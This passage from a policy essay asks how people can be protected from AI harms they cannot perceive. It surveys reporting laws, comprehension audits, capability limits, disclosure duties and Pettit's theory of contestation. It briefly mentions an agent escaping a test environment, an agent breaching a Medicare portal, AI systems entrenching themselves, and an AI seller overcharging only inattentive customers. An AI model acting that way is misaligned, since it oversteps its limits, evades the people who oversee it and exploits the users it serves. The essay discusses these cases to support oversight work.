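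Other rules do not require the victim to notice anything. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act. An organisation could pursue the $3 overcharge on behalf of two million people, but it would have to discover the overcharge first. The July amendments also gave the EU's AI Office power to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models and impose fines.

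A less conspicuous amendment to the AI Act may matter more for finding hidden harm. It gives companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive data, such as people's race, to detect and correct bias. A company needs to know people's race to test whether a system discriminates by race, but the GDPR restricts the use of that data. Obermeyer and colleagues could do their work only because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

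In the United States, California and New York require developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are valuable because they don't depend on anyone suspecting a problem first. But if the auditors check only whether a developer follows its own safety plan, they could repeat the actuaries' mistake of testing a system against the wrong standard.

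### Three months without a warning

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

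For those months, Australians did not know there was anything to contest. A patient cannot feel an intrusion into a data portal, and if her own government did not know about it, she could hardly have found out herself. She needed someone with the facts to be under a duty to pass them on, and better rights of appeal would not have helped.

California's reporting law was already in force in June, but it was not designed for a case like this. Developers report critical incidents to a state agency, and the law defines these narrowly, for example as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so a breach with minor direct effects may well not have qualified. To protect Medicare patients, a reporting duty would have to cover smaller incidents and require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent had entered. That organisation could then warn the people affected.

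Even a well-drafted duty of this kind works only for events a developer can recognise. An intrusion usually leaves records an engineer can find. But if an AI adviser is slowly making its customers worse off and neither they nor the company has noticed, the 72-hour period never begins.

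## What could stand in for contestation where people cannot judge?

A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents does not help if nobody recognises the incident. People who cannot judge what an AI system does need protection that does not begin with someone noticing a harm. The table compares four candidates. Each still requires people to judge something, though this is sometimes easier than judging whether the AI system's work is good.

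| Response | Best case | Main cost | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI to work people can understand | Somebody who follows the work can object to it | Useful work that nobody can follow goes undone | Whether they really understand it |
| Aim AI at what people would contest if they understood | It protects people who never complain | A company can dismiss real complaints as misunderstandings | What an informed person would conclude |
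| Give AI good values, or a duty to disclose harm | The system reports harms nobody asked about | Needless warnings, and power for whoever writes the values | Which values to choose, and whether the system follows them |
| Keep actions slow and reversible | Late discovery still helps | Delay, and lost ground to faster rivals | Whether something has gone wrong, and what to go back to |

### Keeping AI to work people can follow

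In a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano imagined an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that no human can follow. Physicists can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they avoid the risk but permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them.

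They would give up less if they also accepted work they could check without understanding it. The physicists can measure whether the beam reaches the promised energy, just as anyone can use Lean to check a proof they can't read. But if a magnet will crack after ten years of radiation, measuring the beam won't reveal it, and somebody would have to think to test for that separately.

Competition makes refusal harder. Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, since nobody can go slowly while others hurry. But he expected some of the problem, perhaps a third, to remain even without competition, because most people want nicer things next year.

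A company that wants to keep its work within human understanding has to find out whether its staff still understand that work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

In a comprehension audit, an auditor, ideally from outside the company, picks a piece of research or development, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model learns. The auditor studies it before telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice. As in a thesis defence, they explain what they did and why, without using AI to produce the answers. For every important point, at least one of them must be able to answer. They need to understand the design, the software and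 the process they followed thoroughly, and know the results well. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry understands that well enough.

The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

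A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, the chance that 17 random audits find no failure is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. Rarer failures take more audits to find. If teams fail to understand 5% of their work, 17 audits have only a 58% chance of finding a failure, and raising that chance to 99% takes 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public software projects. By the second quarter of 2026, regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. Reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 36% of the earlier rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers seem to be writing roughly as much as before, but across far more code.

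An auditor can discover that nobody understands a piece of work without knowing whether it contains an error, so the test is usable even where errors are very hard to find. But people can explain a flawed design fluently. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, a researcher could explain every line of the test for scheming without realising that the model might recognise the test from its file name. The exemption for the model's behaviour is a larger gap, because a company could pass every audit of how it trained an AI adviser and still not know why the adviser recommends one policy over another. No company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company's cooperation may hesitate to fail it.

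### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

Companies could also limit how capable AI systems become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman want limits even on perfectly aligned AI because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

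*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argued for a shared rule by saying that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

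They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen at random among four words each time. The replies to the proposal mostly discuss pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

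In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but he listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss is measured after a model has learned from text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

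Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. Catching subtler tricks would require auditors who can read the training methods and data.

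Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. This matters for harms people miss because, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on a poor proxy made errors harder to detect. Kaplan would therefore also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit is incomplete, but would still adopt it if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would slow progress and companies could improve it later.

 

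Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring AI, and the share of model development that AI does itself, deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance. Neither perplexity nor a general ability score shows how well people can judge a system's work. A more direct test would be to plant errors in that work and measure the share that reviewers catch, with a pause if the share fell too low. This would cover only errors that somebody understood well enough to plant. A limit also has to specify which people must still be able to judge the AI's work. The shopkeeper already could not judge AI-written code years ago, so a limit based on what security engineers can judge protects him only if an engineer looks at his website.

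### What people would contest if they understood

Companies could let AI do work that people can't follow, but direct it to avoid anything those people would contest if they understood it. This approach relies on hypothetical contestation, which is the challenge a person would make if they had the relevant facts, skills and concepts.

Peter Railton used a similar idea in *Moral Realism* (1986) to explain what is good for a person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. If he knew, he would want himself to drink clear liquids instead. A system that followed this informed preference would offer him water, even though he would never have complained about the milk.

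Lonnie's case is easy because one medical fact settles it. The man who quarrelled with his brother might forgive the loan after reading about his brother's year out of work, but not after reading a list of his brother's broken promises. Both accounts could be true. Somebody has to decide which facts he reads, in what order, and when he has read enough. The writing-assistant experiments suggest that these choices can change his answer.

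Informed people also disagree. Suppose a company tells 100 customers of its shopping assistant about the commission on the kettle, and 60 object while 40 don't care. Even though these customers understand the commission, the company still has to decide whether to change the assistant for everyone or try to predict which customers would object.

A panel like this is still the best check on the idea. The company can explain a random sample of decisions to the people affected, record their objections and test whether its system predicted them. It should also treat any actual complaint as evidence against the prediction. Otherwise it can answer every critic by saying she would agree if she understood, which is the worst use of this idea.

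The panel fails when nobody can explain the decision to its members. Christiano proposes iterative amplification as a way around this. A person uses several copies of the current AI system as assistants, and together they judge a slightly more capable system. They repeat this as the system improves. He told 80,000 Hours that by the end the human's role becomes "kind of minimal". The verdict meant to reflect full understanding would then come mostly from AI systems, and people would need some other reason to trust it.

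Training a system on the panel's reactions would also bring back the problem of rewarding approval, since a soothing explanation can prevent objections just as effectively as an honest one.

### Good values and a duty to disclose

If predicting objections is too hard, developers could give AI substantive values, such as honesty and care for the user's interests, and require it to disclose harms without being asked. The website system would tell the shopkeeper about the leak, and the shopping assistant would mention its commission, even if neither user suspected anything. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that teaching a system the reasons for good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations.

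A duty to disclose needs a threshold, because an assistant that reported every conceivable harm would bury a serious one, such as a leak, among trivial warnings. Limiting reports to serious harms would require a standard of seriousness. The assistant would also need to recognise the harm. If it has learned that healthy-looking sales figures mean a satisfied customer, it may miss a harm those figures hide and fail to report it without any intent to deceive.

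The people who write an AI system's values have blind spots too. Before women had named sexual harassment, a list of workplace harms would probably have left it out, and a system that followed the list perfectly would not have helped Carmita Wood. A general instruction to prevent unfair treatment might have covered her case, but only if the system applied it in a way its writers had not foreseen. They would then have had to decide whether the system's judgment of fairness was better than theirs or mistaken.

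Checking that a system follows a principle is at least as difficult as writing the principle. Suppose the makers of the American health algorithm had written that it must put the sickest patients first, and had then tested this by comparing its predictions with the cost of care. The algorithm would have passed, even though cost is a poor measure of how sick patients are. Christiano made the related point that a weak system can simply aim to do something that looks good to a person, but for a very capable system, defining the right behaviour becomes a philosophical problem when no human understands what the system is doing.

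Having more people write a model's rules would help with some of this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes a "public constitutional AI", in which a political community adopts the rules through public procedures, publishes the reasons for them and revises them at intervals. Citizens could petition for changes, and the responsible institution would have a duty to respond. A public process could include patients, tenants and dispatchers who know things that a company's staff do not. But it would do little about a harm that none of them could recognise, and the petitions would again come from people who had noticed something.

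### Slow and reversible actions

People could plan for discovering some harms late, so that the discovery still helps. Suppose a new version of an AI system will harm one in 200 of its million users, and the harm takes six months to appear. If the company releases it to everyone at once, 5,000 people are harmed before anybody knows. If the company first releases it to 1% of users and waits seven months, about 50 people are harmed, and the company can return to the old version.

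The waiting period has to be longer than the time the harm takes to appear. A seven-month trial would not show that an AI tutor leaves pupils weak at algebra two years later. Waiting gives people more time to judge, but somebody still has to look for the harm during the trial and recognise it.

Delay can also do harm. A patient may die while a hospital is still testing a treatment that might have helped. Larsen and colleagues note that during a pause in training more capable models, companies may keep discovering better methods without using them. Progress could then jump if the pause ends suddenly or one company breaks it. They still think the time gained is usually worth having.

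Some harms cannot be reversed. The shopkeeper can't make a stranger forget his customers' addresses, even if he repairs his website. Other harms become irreversible through a series of steps that were each easy to undo. The manufacturer could have left his adviser's software cheaply after the first recommendation, but after the third it would have cost him $150,000. The delivery company could legally rehire 90 dispatchers whenever it liked, but by the ninth year it might find few people who still knew the job, and its rivals' prices would make rehiring ruinous. Christiano warned that systems with an objective can also entrench themselves and become hard to remove.

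Going slowly offers little protection against harms that are already gradual. A sudden loss of influence would give people a clear before and after. If the same loss takes 30 years, many of those affected will never have known anything else, just as the shipyard workers thought their breathlessness was normal. To guard against this, a society would have to decide in advance which abilities it refused to lose, such as running a tax office without AI, and test them regularly. For instance, a city could run its offices by hand for one week a year. This would be expensive, and people would still have to choose the right abilities to preserve.

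Reversal can also create new victims. When England restored its pupils' grades in 2020, the following year's candidates had to compete with them.

### What contestation is worth apart from correcting errors

People value the right to object even when objecting doesn't make decisions more accurate. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave an influential reason in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases, but only because the master allows it. Pettit called this condition domination. Freedom from domination requires that the powerful be unable to interfere at will, however well they behave.

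Voting alone does not secure this, because a majority can dominate a minority. Pettit therefore wanted citizens to be able to contest decisions effectively. For that, those in power must give reasons that people can challenge, and people need a channel for their objections and a forum that hears them properly. On this view, an AI system that allocated hospital beds perfectly would still resemble the kind master if patients had no way to challenge it.

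Abiri, who draws on Pettit among others, is concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people subject to a power widely believe it is exercised rightfully. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues good objectives safely, while legitimacy concerns who had the right to set those objectives and whether people accept that authority. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. He cites social media as a precedent, because it gave far more people a voice and people were still angry that a few companies set the rules for public speech.

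Abiri describes contestation as "a credible second look". People should be able to question a decision, have someone impartial reconsider it by a fixed deadline, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense to them. He wants remedies to repair the rules as well as individual outcomes, which would take a complaint to the last step of the correction loop. England's exam grading supports his view, because it lost public confidence even where it worked as intended.

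### Does the right protect people who cannot know when to use it?

Pettit requires that citizens be able to contest a decision that conflicts with their interests as they perceive them. When nobody perceives a harm, this condition is met automatically, because there is no perceived conflict. The patient whom the health algorithm passed over could have had excellent appeal rights and still have had no protection from it. Pettit could reply that contestation requires reasons and information as well as a complaints procedure, and that campaigning groups can teach people to recognise injuries they had put up with. That reply works if someone can find the information and explain it, but this becomes doubtful as AI exceeds people's ability to judge it.

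The right to contest can protect people who never notice a harm, because others may notice it and complain. If a company secretly overcharges all 10,000 of its customers, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A company that fears complaints therefore has a reason not to overcharge anyone. This protection disappears if nobody can notice, and weakens if the system can tell who is likely to. An AI seller could overcharge only its least attentive customers, leaving the rest with nothing to report. Fear of complaints also can't prevent errors the company hasn't noticed, though it may persuade the company to search harder for them.

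People can also object to a power without knowing of any harm it has done. A patient might refuse to let a secret formula decide her care, and a union might demand that a human dispatcher be able to stop the vans. They need to know that the system exists and who controls it, which is much easier to learn than whether its decisions are good. This may be the most useful part of Pettit's view for advanced AI, because the kind master's slave has a grievance even if he never catches his master in a mistake. But people can understand their position and still be unable to change it, as the dispatchers were by the ninth year.

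Legitimacy offers weaker protection, because it depends on what people believe. The health algorithm provoked no crisis before researchers exposed it, since patients saw nothing to question. Procedure alone can also lead people to see a system as legitimate. Abiri cites experiments in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which the outward form of legality made people more accepting of controversial policies, including online censorship, even without guarantees of rights or independent courts. Fair treatment by officials had a larger effect. An appeals system could similarly reassure people about an AI system even if the AI's worst errors are never appealed.

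Abiri calls the deliberate version of this "legitimacy-washing" and wants real quality controls behind the procedures. A company could at least state which harms its appeals process is likely to miss and what it does to look for them. People who read that statement will be less reassured by a low number of complaints, and they can make practical use of their right to object if an auditor or a journalist later shows them a harm they could not have seen themselves.
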